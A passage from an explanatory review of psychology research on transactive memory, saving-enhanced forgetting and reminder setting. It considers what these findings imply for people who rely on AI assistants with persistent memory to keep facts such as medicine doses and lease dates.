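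The couples saw each other six or seven days a week and had many chances to learn who knew what. An assistant's user is more like the strangers, with only general ideas about computers to go on. If the maker changes what the assistant remembers and what is left to the user, only the user's memory can suffer as the couples' did, and the user needs that memory to check the assistant. For example, a user might have always kept their medicine doses in their head and left dates to the assistant. If a new version starts offering to keep track of medicines, and the Texas result carries over, the user could get worse at remembering doses they used to know. The experiment took one session, so it doesn't show how long this would last. The participants were also young, and although the length of a relationship made no difference to the scores, few of the couples had been together long enough to test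 that properly.

### What talking changes

Wegner's pairs studied in silence. Hollingshead (1998), in *Communication, Learning, and Retrieval in Transactive Memory-Systems*, had dating couples and pairs of strangers learn words from six categories and varied whether they could talk while learning. Couples again recalled more than strangers when they learned in silence, but strangers did better when the pairs could talk.

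A plausible reason is that strangers who can talk will agree on who learns what, whereas couples who talk about it disrupt an arrangement that already worked without discussion. That would fit the harm that Wegner's imposed plan did. It also suggests that people can divide up remembering well without a shared history, provided they can openly agree on who remembers what. An assistant's user can make such an agreement only for the notes they dictate.

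Hollingshead also found that pairs remembered more when they could talk during both learning and recall, or during neither, than when they could talk during only one. Users often talk with the assistant while learning but have to recall without it, as when they go over their medicines in a long conversation and then have to name the doses alone at a pharmacy counter.

In a second paper from the same year, *Retrieval-Processes in Transactive Memory-Systems*, Hollingshead looked at how couples decide whom to believe. Partners pooled their knowledge to answer questions. Face-to-face couples did better than both face-to-face strangers and couples who used a computer conferencing system. They were better at working out which partner was right when only one had known the answer beforehand. A follow-up experiment traced this to nonverbal signals, as couples scored higher when they could see each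 other's expressions and gestures, or hear each other's tone of voice, than when they could do neither.

A wife deciding whether to accept her husband's answer about the boiler, which is the endorsement problem, may know from a slight hesitation that he is guessing. A typed answer from an assistant reads the same whether the software found the answer in its record or the model filled a gap with something likely. Adding a voice would not fix this, because a pause in synthetic speech need not reflect how good the record is. The nearest substitute is a visible link to the source, such as the panel ChatGPT sometimes shows under an answer, but reading it takes more effort than noticing a hesitation.

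Three years later, Hollingshead tested what makes people divide up remembering. *Cognitive Interdependence and Convergent Expectations in Transactive Memory* (2001) describes how she varied whether participants expected their partner to know similar or different things, and whether the incentives favoured remembering the same or different information. Partners divided the material most when they expected different expertise and had an incentive to remember different things, and overlapped most when they expected similar expertise and had an incentive to remember the same things.

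For someone with an assistant, nearly everything favours dividing up what each remembers. The software seems to have a far better memory than they do, and remembering the same facts themselves takes effort that brings no immediate reward. Unlike a spouse, the assistant also does not depend on them to remember anything. But they would need to remember some of the same facts to catch an error such as a wrong dose.

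### Couples who have been married for decades

College couples have only begun to build a shared memory. For *Collaborative Facilitation in Older Couples* (2018), Barnier, Harris and colleagues visited 39 Australian couples aged 68 to 90 who had been married for an average of 49 years. Husband and wife first worked alone in separate rooms. They learned a list of 24 words over several attempts, named as many European countries as they could, and listed mutual friends and acquaintances. A week later they did the same tasks together, with a new word list.

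Two people will nearly always remember more than one person, so the researchers set a harder standard. They merged the two separate lists from the first week, counted duplicates once, and tested whether the couple together could remember more than that total. Pairs of strangers usually remember less together than their merged lists contain, probably because each disrupts the other's way of searching their memory.

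| Task | Separate lists merged | Together |
|---|---|---|
| Words, first attempt | 13.81 | 11.92 |
| Words, after practice and a delay | 20.51 | 20.43 |
| European countries | 26.56 | 29.79 |
| Mutual friends | 30.85 | 47.64 |

Half a century of marriage did not help couples recall an unfamiliar word list. But when they named their friends together, they produced over 50% more names than their merged solo lists contained. Practice may explain some of this gain, since everyone worked alone first. Barnier and colleagues reply that 32 of the couples did about as well when they returned two years later, but they compared these results with the original solo lists, so this does not fully rule out practice. Couples also had four minutes together, while each spouse had only two minutes alone. Barnier and colleagues answer this objection better, because most people working alone had run out of names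 before their time was up.

Some couples gained much more than others, and those who gained most on the countries, the friends and the practised word list tended to do so again two years later. Neither how close the spouses said they were nor how long they had been married predicted the gain. Couples who did more to organise the search aloud, with remarks such as "Let's start with our church friends", gained more on the friends task and on the first attempt at the words, though not on the countries. The correlations were modest, at 0.37 and 0.35.

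In *Features of successful and unsuccessful collaborative memory conversations in long-married couples*, Harris, Barnier and colleagues (2019) studied the conversations in more detail. The number of couples and the tasks match those of the 2018 paper, so this is probably the same group rather than independent confirmation. Couples did better when they cued each other, responded to those cues, repeated what the other had said, encouraged each other and kept going. When one spouse corrected the other or knew far more, or the two disagreed about how to proceed, couples tended to slip into monologue, but they did not remember less overall. The researchers only observed these habits, so they can't tell whether cueing helped people remember or whether couples who were remembering well had more cues to give.

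If cueing does help, most assistants give the wrong kind of help. A spouse who asks "Who did we meet on that trip?" leaves the other to remember. An assistant with memory supplies the fact, so the user gets no practice. It could instead ask, for instance, "Didn't one of your doses change this summer?" before giving advice on a cold remedy, and the user might then catch a change that was never recorded. The spouses had also met the same friends, so both had memories to search, whereas an assistant has only what the user typed or connected to it.

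Remembering together can also add details. *Reaping what they sow*, by Barnier, Priddis and colleagues, found that 20 long-married couples produced more relevant details of past events together than alone. In *Long-married couples recall their wedding day* (2020), 39 couples described the day separately and then jointly, and the joint accounts included many details that neither spouse had given alone. What the wives said affected what the husbands recalled, but the study did not find the reverse.

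Counting details does not show which memories were recovered and which were invented. Once a couple have discussed something, their accounts of it are no longer independent. The same problems arise when a user discusses a job offer with an assistant, but the user can read the transcript to see who raised each reason first.

### Building a radio

Work teams show more clearly how people learn who knows what, because researchers can control the group's whole history. In *Group Versus Individual Training and Group-Performance*, Liang and colleagues (1995) taught people to assemble transistor radios, some in groups of three and others individually. A week later, everyone recalled the procedure and built a radio in a group of three. People who had trained together stayed in the same groups, while those who had trained individually joined new ones. The groups that had trained together recalled more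 of the procedure and built better radios.

People who train together also get to know each other, which alone might explain the result. Liang and colleagues used videotapes of the groups to compare explanations and concluded that the training worked mainly by building transactive memory. Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, list the signs of transactive memory: members know different things, rely on each other's knowledge and coordinate well. They report that later studies in laboratories and workplaces have consistently linked transactive memory to better group performance.

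During training, team members could watch each other learn, so they saw who understood the wiring and who kept putting a part in backwards. Users don't get this view of what an assistant is storing, especially when a background process synthesizes the record.

Another limitation of the radio study is that it tested everyone in groups. The results show how well three people built a radio together, but not whether any one of them could have built it alone or spotted a colleague's mistake, which matters most for oversight. A group can get better at the task while each member gets worse at checking the others. Lewis and Herndon regard such specialisation as a strength, because members who can leave other subjects to their colleagues have time to go deeper into their own. But a user who leaves personal facts to an assistant doesn't necessarily use the freed effort to learn something else.

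### When one member changes

Lewis, Belliveau and colleagues (2007), in *Group cognition, membership change, and performance*, let laboratory groups develop a transactive memory and then replaced some of the members. The remaining members kept using the old division of labour, although it no longer matched the group's membership, and their performance suffered. Argote, Aven and Kush (2018), in *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory*, report that groups with one new member did worse than both groups that stayed the same and groups in which everyone was new. The old members tended to ignore the newcomer's contributions and to expect the newcomer to fill the departed member's role.

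A complete change of group did less damage than a partial one. People in an entirely new group know they have no arrangement and have to make one, but when most of the group stays the same, little prompts them to look for the one part of their arrangement that is now wrong.

An update to an assistant resembles the partial change. The name, the app and the user's habits stay the same while the software starts keeping different things, so the change is harder to notice than a new colleague. After ChatGPT's change of system in June 2026, for example, a user who still expected to find important facts on the old list was following a habit suited to the previous version. By the same reasoning, someone who switches from ChatGPT to Claude may be more careful than someone whose assistant is updated, because they know they are starting again. Nobody has tested this on assistants, and the comparison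 is imperfect because a departing colleague takes their knowledge with them, whereas an updated assistant may still have every old chat and only select from them differently.

Lewis and colleagues also found that the problem disappeared when they told the remaining members to think, before starting work, about what the group knew. Lewis and Herndon add that these groups did better than groups whose membership had not changed. For a user, the equivalent would be to list what they rely on the assistant to keep after an update, then check whether it is still there. This takes little effort, but the user has to notice the update, whereas the team members had an experimenter to prompt them.

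Turnover sometimes helps a group. Argote and colleagues gave 109 groups of four people two problem-solving tasks. In some groups everyone could communicate with everyone else, and in others all messages had to go through one central member. Replacing a member harmed the groups with open communication, which had adapted how they worked to their particular members. It helped the centralised groups, whose routine was obvious to a newcomer and did not depend on who filled each place, so they could use the new person's ideas. The tasks called for creative solutions, where fresh ideas are most useful, but fresh ideas would not help a user who wants an accurate lease date.

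The point about routines applies better to AI assistants. Checking the pharmacy label before taking any new medicine works with any assistant and any version of it, but a user who checks only when the assistant seems unsure about their medicines is relying on how one version behaves. That routine may fail after the next update without any sign that it has.

### Teams that include an AI

Researchers have begun to ask whether software can be a member of a transactive memory system. Rubin (2025), in *Teamwork makes the dream work*, notes that human teams with transactive memory have a clear advantage, but that it is uncertain whether human-AI teams could develop it. The early evidence is mostly about an AI's general knowledge of the world, and much less about what it has stored about one person.

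Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, observed 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses working with an AI in a simulated clinical setting. According to Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, teams that used the AI as a source of knowledge came up with more new hypotheses and spoke up more often, but only if they were already performing well. The study was observational, so good teams may simply have made better use of whatever they had. All the teams also had colleagues at the bedside who could question what the AI told them, which someone asking about a cold remedy at home usually doesn't have.

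For *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026) interviewed 14 people who regularly used generative AI at work, most of them daily. They had learned what the AI was good at, but the AI took account of their expertise only temporarily. They gave the instructions, and the AI rarely took the initiative. Persistent memory may change part of this, since an assistant can now keep a note that its user is a nurse. However, the assistant can't tell from that note which facts the nurse still remembers.

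The interviewees were happy to let the AI polish text whose content they had already checked, but they doubted facts it supplied and felt they had to verify them. They were less careful with people. One said of a supervisor, "if he says it like that, then it must be that way". Fourteen interviews can't show how common any of this is, but users may also trust facts that an assistant remembers for them. When it recalls a dose they once gave it, they may treat the dose like text they have already checked, even when it is out of date, because it came from them.

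Akgun and Toker surveyed 891 college students, 645 in the United States and 246 in Türkiye, about academic work they had done with generative AI. Students' confidence in the partnership did not directly predict whether they thought critically about the task. Experience with the tool predicted critical thinking only indirectly, through the habits of dividing and coordinating work with the AI and reworking its output instead of accepting it as is. This is encouraging for those who hope people can rely on an AI and still check it. However, the students reported on themselves at a single point in time, and the survey measured critical thinking with one yes-or-no question about whether they had ever done any on that task. Students who like to think things through may also be more likely to rework the AI's output.

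Most surveys of transactive memory rely on the three signs from the radio study, which they call specialisation, credibility and coordination. Lewis and Herndon warn that these are symptoms of a shared system, not its parts, and that none of them means much alone. Several people answer the questions in a human team, but only the user can answer them about an AI, so a high score could come from someone who trusts the tool and finds it smooth to use, even if there is no shared system. For this reason, *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026), which studies software developers, treats credibility as a judgement about human teammates and trust in an AI as something separate. Wegner's measure of agreement was more direct. Its equivalent here would be to ask users to list what they think their assistant has stored and compare the list with the record.

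*When AI Joins the Team!* also raises the possibility that AI tools affect what a team knows by changing how often its members ask each other questions, which is how they keep up to date on who knows what. Studies of one user and one assistant miss this possibility. Couples could be affected in the same way. If both partners start asking an assistant when the lease ends, neither has a reason to ask the other, and they may gradually lose track of which of them has the signed copy.

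## Experiments on saving information to a device

In 2011, twenty years after the study of dating couples, Wegner and two other psychologists, Betsy Sparrow and Jenny Liu, published four experiments in *Science* testing whether people also rely on computers to remember things for them. Computer files make it easier to test what people forget once they expect to have a copy, because a file, unlike a spouse or a colleague, returns exactly what someone put into it.

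The results became known as the "Google effect", a name that now covers several claims. *Google effects on memory*, a later meta-analysis of research on heavy internet searching, uses it for the idea that people rely on the internet for knowledge instead of remembering things themselves. The 2011 experiments tested a narrower claim. The British Psychological Society pointed out that they did not involve the internet, and that the results might have been similar if people had written the facts in notebooks or told them to friends.

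### Four experiments with trivia

In the first experiment, students answered a block of easy questions and a block of hard ones, such as whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons. After each block, they kept a six-digit number in mind while they saw words in red or blue and pressed a key to show the colour. People are usually slower at this when the word holds their attention. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions*, reports that the students responded more slowly to computer words such as "Google" than to unrelated words such as "Target", especially after hard questions. Sparrow and colleagues concluded that not knowing an answer makes people think of looking it up.

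The second experiment is closer to what happens with an assistant. Participants typed 40 trivia statements into a computer. Some believed it would save the statements, and others believed it would erase them. Those who expected the computer to erase the statements remembered more of them, according to *Saving-enhanced memory in the real world* (Flusberg and Ramos, 2018). Telling people to try to remember the statements made no difference.

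The third experiment tested recognition. Participants again typed statements, and for each one the computer displayed a message that it had been erased or saved in a particular place. Later they judged whether a statement was exactly the one they had seen, whether the computer had saved it and, if so, where. The first question tests memory for the fact, and the other two test the directory, meaning memory for where information can be found.

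In the fourth experiment, the computer saved every statement in a folder with a bland name such as "facts" or "items". Participants then tried to recall both the statements and the folders. They were much more likely to remember the folder than the statement, and they tended to remember one or the other rather than both. Sparrow and colleagues interpreted this as the transactive memory Wegner had described in couples, with the computer as the partner.

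A one-word folder name is easier to remember than a whole sentence, so higher scores for folders don't show that people remembered the location instead of the fact. Their tendency to remember either the fact or the folder, but not both, is better evidence of this. If that tendency holds up, it would be a sensible way to use a filing system, since the location matters most when the fact is forgotten. However, someone who tells an assistant about their medicines gets no folder name to remember.

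### What survived replication

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments that the two journals published between 2010 and 2015. They chose the Sparrow paper's first experiment, which measured reaction times. They tested 104 people, then added more to reach 234, and found that hard questions did not significantly slow responses to computer words.

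Sparrow, who had not supplied materials for the replication, replied in 2018 that it differed from the original in important ways. The replicators showed each word more than once and gave people a number to remember once per block instead of before every word. They also used computer words chosen in 2006, such as "modem", which Sparrow considered out of date.

Hesselmann then repeated the experiment in Germany with these objections in mind. Each participant saw each word only once and had a new number to remember every time. The computer words were current, such as "WLAN" and "smartphone", and 31 other people had confirmed that the words made them think of the internet. The table gives the average response times of the 89 people in the main analysis.

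| | Computer words | Other words |
|---|---|---|
| After easy questions | 901 ms | 830 ms |
| After hard questions | 821 ms | 825 ms |

If hard questions made people think of the internet, the gap between the two kinds of word should have been wider after hard questions. Instead it disappeared, though this change could have been due to chance. Hesselmann calculated that the data were about five times as likely if hard questions had no such effect as if they did. Hesselmann had not originally planned to leave out participants over 44, but including all 117 participants raised the ratio to about nine.

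Hesselmann also found problems in the original study. Its main result came from four words, "Google", "Yahoo", "Target" and "Nike", and each student's reaction to each word was measured in a single trial. The paper doesn't explain why the researchers picked those four. Its supplement reports an even larger effect for the remaining words, which Hesselmann finds hard to reconcile with the published averages. The number of students is also unclear, since different parts of the record imply 46 or 69.

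Of the participants who told Hesselmann what they do when they face a hard question in daily life, 73% said they look it up online. But the claim that a hard question automatically brings computers to mind strongly enough to slow people down on another task failed to replicate.

These failures concern only the first experiment in the 2011 paper, though they are sometimes taken as refuting all of it. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, reproduced the finding that people remember less of what they believe a computer has saved. They did so in two experiments, the second of which showed that the effect held across ten trivia topics. The effect appeared only when participants had first completed a practice phase in which saving worked. When saving was unreliable during practice, they remembered saved and deleted statements about equally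 well.

This condition makes the finding more believable, because people have little reason to stop remembering something if the saved copy might not be there. It also means that the loss depends on their experience with the store. A failed save is obvious during practice in the laboratory, but users of an assistant may not notice when it fails to bring up a dose of medicine. They do notice when it brings up their lease at the right moment, so experience could lead them to overestimate how reliable the store is.

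### Saving one list to learn another

People may find it easier to learn something new when they stop trying to remember something else. Stone and Storm, in *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning*, tested this with 20 students and lists of ten common nouns. In each of six rounds, a student studied a file containing one list for 20 seconds, then either saved the file or closed it without saving. The student then studied a second list for 20 seconds, counted backwards in threes and tried to recall the second list. Students recalled an average of 43% of the second list after saving the first, compared with 33% after closing it without saving. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 3 to 17 percentage points.

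The benefit also depends on students trusting that they can get the saved file back. In a second experiment with 48 students, it disappeared when they had been warned that the file might not be accessible, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*. Scientific American reports that there was also no benefit when the first file contained only two words. This suggests that saving helps by keeping the old words from interfering with the new ones, since two words are too few to interfere much.

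Flusberg and Ramos repeated the experiment without a computer. Fifty students studied printed lists and either put the first one in a folder or fed it into a shredder. They remembered an average of 3.89 words from the second list after filing the first and 3.29 after shredding it, a gain of about 18%. The effect was smaller than in the computer version but statistically significant (p = .002), which supports the British Psychological Society's point that notebooks may have the same effect as computers. *The saving enhanced memory effect can be observed* (Fellers and Storm, 2024) reports that saving can help memory even when people save only some of the items. This is relevant to assistants, which also keep only part of what users tell them.

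The procedure favored saving in one respect. Students who had saved the first list knew they would study it for another 20 seconds before being tested on it, so they could safely stop thinking about it for a minute or two. Someone who gives an assistant their medicine doses may also benefit by concentrating better on a letter from their landlord that evening, but they have no set time to study the doses again and will still need them months later.

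The drawback and the benefit of saving thus both depend on whether people think they can get the information back. Frequent warnings from an assistant that its memory may fail could keep users remembering for themselves, but could also remove the relief that made the feature useful. Such warnings are probably justified only for the few facts where a mistake could do serious harm.

### Effort rather than the act of saving

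Trivia experiments can't easily show whether saving itself weakens memory or whether people put less effort into remembering what they have saved. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) reports three experiments, with 172 students each, that came closer to separating these two explanations.

Students copied patterns of everyday objects, such as food and kitchenware, on a tablet by dragging each object into its place in an empty grid. They could see only the original pattern or their own copy at any one time. A student could memorise several objects before switching to the copy, or look back at the original repeatedly. Frequent looking back counted as offloading, because the student was relying on the screen instead of memory for most of the pattern.

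The first experiment used 20 patterns of 12 objects. Half the students could look back immediately, while the others had to wait two seconds each time. After finishing the patterns and two unrelated tasks, everyone took a surprise test in which they had to rebuild all the patterns from memory.

| Average per pattern | No wait | Two-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| Times the student opened the original | 3.61 | 2.31 |
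| Seconds to copy, excluding waits | 49.3 | 55.1 |
| Objects later put in the right place, out of 12 | 5.91 | 7.07 |

Looking back more often saved about six seconds per pattern with no loss of accuracy, but students later remembered about one fewer object in its right place. Students who had to wait two seconds may have used the time to rehearse. Grinschgl and colleagues tested this statistically and found that how often students looked back accounted for most of the difference in memory. That analysis was exploratory and can't entirely rule out rehearsal.

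In the second experiment, which used eight objects per pattern, the researchers told half the students that a memory test would follow. These students looked back less often and remembered more. Among students with no wait, those who knew about the test later placed an average of 5.17 objects correctly, compared with 4.20 for those who didn't.

The third experiment best separated effort from offloading. Half the students could look back at the original whenever they liked, while the rest could copy only one object at a time and so had to open it at least 12 times. Again, half of each group knew about the memory test.

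| Objects later put in the right place, out of 12 | Not told of test | Told of test |
|---|---|---|
| Free to choose how often to look | 4.69 | 5.18 |
| Forced to look back for every object | 1.84 | 4.18 |

Students who had to look back for every object and expected no test remembered very little. Those who did the same copying but knew about the test remembered more than twice as much. Both groups offloaded as much as the task allowed, so the difference came from whether students were also trying to remember.

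The recovery was not quite complete. Among students who knew about the test, those forced to look back still placed one object fewer than those free to choose. This gap was not statistically significant, but 43 students in each group may have been too few to detect a real difference of that size. The students forced to look back also recognised significantly fewer of the objects themselves, 9.34 out of 12 compared with 10.20. They spent about ten seconds longer on each pattern when they knew about the test, or more than three minutes over 20 patterns. Grinschgl and colleagues accept that the extra time may explain part of the improvement.

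Research on photography fits this explanation. Flusberg and Ramos describe a 2014 study by Henkel in which people on a museum tour remembered less about objects they had photographed than about objects they had only looked at. The loss disappeared when Henkel told them to zoom in on a small part of each object first, which made them look closely even though they still took the photograph. Flusberg and Ramos also cite later work in which choosing to take photographs sometimes improved visual memory.

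In the second Sparrow experiment, by contrast, telling people to remember the trivia made no difference. Grinschgl and colleagues note this conflict but don't guess at its cause because the two tasks have so little in common. The instructions may have meant different things to the two groups, since students copying patterns knew they would be tested, whereas people told to remember trivia could still think they had the file. If so, a general reminder to "keep this in mind" may do little for an assistant's user, and telling them to expect to need to recall the dose when their phone is dead would be more effective.

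Users usually get no warning that they will need to recall a personal fact. A user types in their doses to get an answer about two medicines, just as the students copied a pattern to complete it, and doesn't expect a pharmacist to ask for the doses months later. The result from the forced group suggests that this forgetting is avoidable. A user who wants to remember the doses can give them to the assistant and also learn them, though learning them takes time that the assistant was supposed to save.

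### Choosing what to save

Hu and colleagues let participants choose what to save, whereas the researchers made that choice in the trivia and word-list experiments. In their first experiment, 27 people studied lists of 40 word pairs and could save up to half of each list. Half the pairs were easy because the words were related, and the rest were hard because the words were unrelated. Participants saved 75% of the hard pairs and only 15% of the easy ones.

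In the test, participants saw the first word of each pair and had to type the second. On half the trials, no help was available. On the other half, they could give up three points for help, which showed them the first two letters of the answer if they had saved the pair and nothing if they had not. They gained 20 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one, a difference of 40 points. Using help therefore increased their expected score whenever it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 3/40, or 7.5 percentage points.

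People used the store sensibly. They asked for help more often with hard pairs than with easy ones, and more often with saved pairs than with unsaved ones. The second result suggests that they knew which pairs they had saved, since asking about an unsaved pair lost them points and gave them no hint. They had gained this knowledge by deciding for themselves which pairs to save.

Without help, participants remembered fewer of the saved pairs than of the unsaved ones. They had chosen to save the pairs they expected to forget, so this result doesn't show that saving caused the forgetting. Similarly, if a survey found that users couldn't recall much of what their assistant had stored, they may have stopped remembering those facts because the assistant had them, or they may have told it things they would have forgotten anyway. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to choose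 at random which facts the assistant keeps.

In three further experiments, with 107 people in total, Hu and colleagues also had participants rate their confidence in their memory. Less confident people asked for help more often, even after the researchers controlled for how good their memories were. The correlations were −0.66, −0.51 and −0.43. So two people with equally good memories may use a store quite differently because one trusts their memory more, and people who are overconfident risk not asking for help when they need it.

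A person's habits may also differ between tasks. In *Individual differences in cognitive offloading*, Meyerhoff, Grinschgl and colleagues (2021) gave students the pattern-copying task and a task in which they could set reminders, each on two consecutive days. Within each task, students were consistent from day to day, but how much they offloaded in one task did not predict how much they did in the other. Someone who constantly looks back while copying a pattern may seldom set a reminder, and neither habit is a safe guide to what that person would leave to an assistant.

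### Mistaking the internet's knowledge for one's own

Confidence may guide people's decisions to look things up, and looking things up can in turn change their confidence. In 2015, Fisher, Goddu and Keil reported nine experiments in which searching for information online led people to overestimate how much they knew themselves, because they mistook information on the web for their own knowledge.

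In 2017, Storm, Stone and Benjamin found that people who had used the internet to answer some questions were more likely to use it for later ones, even relatively easy ones. This is compatible with the 2015 result, although people who think they know more might be expected to search less. People may search out of habit and still believe they could have answered without the internet, and the habit then keeps them from finding out if they are wrong.

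An assistant with memory might further blur the boundary between what users remember and what they look up. The facts it supplies are about the users, who once knew them, so reading a correct dose in an answer can feel like remembering it. A web search takes a deliberate step, but using the assistant's memory often does not. However, people have more chances to test their knowledge of their own lives than their knowledge of how a zip works. The 2015 and 2017 results don't show which influence is stronger.

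Users could do a simple check by writing down a dose from memory before asking the assistant about it. If they can't, they learn that they depend on the record. Otherwise, they have a figure to compare with the answer. Asking first and then judging whether the answer looks familiar is a much weaker check, because searching seems to distort the sense of familiarity.

### From word lists to a record of one's life

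Participants in these experiments always had some idea of what had happened to the information, because they clicked "save", put a sheet of paper in a folder, or read a message from the computer about their file. An AI assistant, by contrast, often records personal matters without being asked, and audits of real accounts have since measured how frequently this happens.

The saved-or-erased experiments changed what people believed about the file, which suggests that forgetting depends on what users think is in the record rather than what is there. If so, unrequested records may not harm memory more than deliberate ones. A user who doesn't know that the assistant noted the end date of their lease has no reason to stop remembering it, and could still notice if the assistant got it wrong. A user who wrongly believes that the assistant has saved their doses is at greater risk. Someone who believes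 that the assistant remembers everything might treat every remark as saved.

The material in the experiments differs from what people save with an assistant, too. Participants had no use for the trivia after the experiment, but people who take a medicine every morning rehearse the dose whether or not an assistant has saved it. They would be more likely to forget facts that rarely come up, such as a lease date, or facts that have recently changed. The experiments also tested memory within a single session, and the saved files always contained exactly what participants had put in them, so nobody had to decide whether to believe a file.

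The reasons for turning down a job are the hardest to test in this kind of experiment. A researcher can score recall of a word list against the original, but the user had no finished list of reasons before talking to the assistant and may have formed some of them during the conversation.

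## Experiments on reminders and whether people hand over the right things

A tenant who knows that the lease ends on 31 March can still forget to give notice in January. Psychologists call remembering to do something later "prospective memory", and it often fails. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* cites diary studies in which 50–70% of everyday memory failures were forgotten intentions rather than facts or names. Because people routinely use alarms and calendars to remember intentions, researchers have used reminders to test whether people hand over the right things.

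### Why intentions slip

A pharmacist's question prompts a customer to recall their dose, but often nobody asks a person about something they intend to do. They have to remember it at the right moment, usually while busy with something else. Gilbert (2015), in *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment*, describes two ways this can happen. The sight of a mailbox may remind someone to post a letter, or they may keep looking out for a mailbox, which takes effort. Even very able people often fail to remember their intentions at the right moment.

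Intentions tied to a time are harder to remember than those tied to an event. Silva, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) explain in *Between Alarms and Scheduling* that an event can bring the intention to mind by itself, whereas a person has to keep track of the time. The tenant's notice is tied to a time, and nothing in the flat changes at the end of January to remind the tenant to give it.

### The circle task

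In Gilbert's original task, people see ten numbered circles in a box on a screen and drag them to the bottom edge in order. Before they start, they get an instruction to treat one or more circles differently, for example by dragging number 3 to the top. Circle 3 looks like the others, so anyone who has forgotten the instruction will drag it to the bottom. People can rely on memory, or they can move circle 3 close to the top edge before they begin. Its position then reminds them of the instruction when they reach it, like a parcel left by the front door.

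People set more reminders when they had to remember three special circles rather than one, and when a sum interrupted them. They also did worse under those conditions when relying on memory alone, so they were using reminders where they needed them.

The task lasts only seconds, so Gilbert tested whether it predicted what people remember outside the laboratory. He offered the same people small bonuses for visiting a web page two, five and seven days later. Those who did better on the circle task remembered more of the visits. The correlation was small, but more traditional tests of prospective memory predicted the visits less well.

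In 2020 Gilbert and colleagues offered people fewer points if they chose to use reminders, to judge whether people set too many. Each round of this version has 25 circles, ten of them special. Six are on the screen at once, and a new circle replaces each one that leaves. A special circle first appears in the colour of the edge where it belongs, then fades to yellow after two seconds. Before some rounds, people choose between using their own memory, for 10 points per special circle, and setting reminders, for a number that varies from 1 to 9. In other rounds they have to use a given method, which shows how accurate they are with each.

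Suppose someone gets 55% of the special circles right from memory and 100% with reminders. Memory then earns an average of 5.5 points per circle, so they should turn down reminders at 5 points and accept them at 6. The break-even offer is

10 × accuracy from memory ÷ accuracy with reminders

The researchers compare this with the offer at which the person actually switches. If someone should switch at 5.5 points, accepting reminders at 4 shows a bias of 1.5 points towards reminders, and refusing them below 7 shows a bias of 1.5 points against them.

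This is the expected-value rule from the theories of offloading, except that it leaves out the effort of remembering. A person who gives up half a point to avoid that effort therefore counts as biased, though they might think the trade is worthwhile.

### How much reminders help

In the 2020 experiments, people forgot about 45% of the special circles when they used their own memory and about 5% when they used reminders. Reminders also helped people with the weakest memory most. Ball, Peper and colleagues (2022), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity predict benefits to memory*, found that people who could hold more in mind for a short time carried out more of their intentions without reminders, but this advantage disappeared when everyone could set them.

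Reminders help in daily life too. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* describes a 2024 study by Scott and Gilbert of plans people had made for themselves. People were more likely to set reminders for plans they doubted they would remember, and setting reminders was associated with carrying out more plans.

Silva and colleagues asked 152 students in Portugal to email the researcher 48 hours later, at 7 p.m. One group set a reminder such as an alarm, another scheduled the email to go out automatically, and the rest relied on memory. The first two groups both did better than the third. The result for scheduled emails is weak evidence about memory, since those students had nothing left to remember. Students with an alarm still had to recall what it was for and write the message.

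Students with either kind of help were also more confident, but the researchers had to ask the groups different questions. They asked the alarm group how sure they were that they would send the email, and the scheduling group how sure they were that the email would be sent. The second answer measures trust in the email system. Similarly, a user who says they are confident about their medicine doses because the assistant has them may know nothing about the doses and only expect the software to work.

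The students had also watched a three-minute news report about misinformation, and all three groups later recalled about the same amount of it. Handing over the email did not help them remember the report, whereas saving one word list had helped people learn the next. One email may take up too little memory for handing it over to make a difference.

### Why people set too many

Experiments with the priced version usually find a bias towards reminders. In the 2026 training study, untrained participants got 65% of the circles right from memory and 97% with reminders. On average they should have switched to reminders at an offer of 6.66 points, but they switched at 5.06, a bias of 1.60. The mistake lost them fairly few points. At an offer of 6, reminders earned them about 5.8 points per circle, and memory would have earned 6.5.

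One cause is low confidence. Boldt and Gilbert (2019), in *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, gave the circle task to 363 people and told only about half of them how to set reminders. The others discovered the method but used it less. In both groups, people with less confidence in their memory set more reminders, however good their memory was. Gilbert and colleagues also changed people's confidence by describing the same performance as "excellent work" or as leaving "room for improvement". Praise made people more confident and less reliant on reminders, though they remembered no more than before.

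Low confidence can't be the whole explanation, because people given both praise and easy practice became overconfident and still set too many reminders. Paying people for their performance reduced this bias but didn't remove it, which suggests that some of it comes from avoiding mental effort. Engeler and Gilbert (2020) add in *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting* that people may prefer steady results to a higher average, or want to avoid looking stupid.

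Habit also affects which method people choose. When researchers made people use one method and then let them choose, people tended to stick with it. An assistant whose memory is on by default may start a similar habit, since users get used to having the record before they consider whether they need it.

Not everyone shows this bias. In one experiment, adults aged 65 to 84 overestimated their memory and did worse than younger adults even when they could set reminders. In another, older adults showed no significant bias in either direction. *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting* reports that people who score higher for compulsivity set fewer reminders, and that overconfidence explains only part of this. Advising everyone to rely less on assistants would therefore be wrong for some of the people who most need help.

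### Stressing the cost

*Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses* reports an attempt to reduce the bias by changing only how the points were described. In the gain version, people earned 10 points for each circle they remembered unaided, 1 to 9 for each one they remembered with a reminder, and nothing for a miss. In the loss version, they lost nothing for each circle they remembered unaided, 1 to 9 points for each one they remembered with a reminder, and 10 for a miss. Every result in the loss version is 10 points lower than in the gain version, so the best choice is the same in both.

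In the first experiment, with 141 people, those who saw the gain version set too many reminders, while those who saw the loss version came closer to the best strategy. A second experiment, in which everyone did both versions, had the same result.

The explanation comes from research on gambling. Most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but they prefer an 80% chance of losing $4,000 to a certain loss of $3,000. Using a reminder is the nearly certain option and relying on memory is the gamble, so describing the points as losses makes people more willing to trust their memory.

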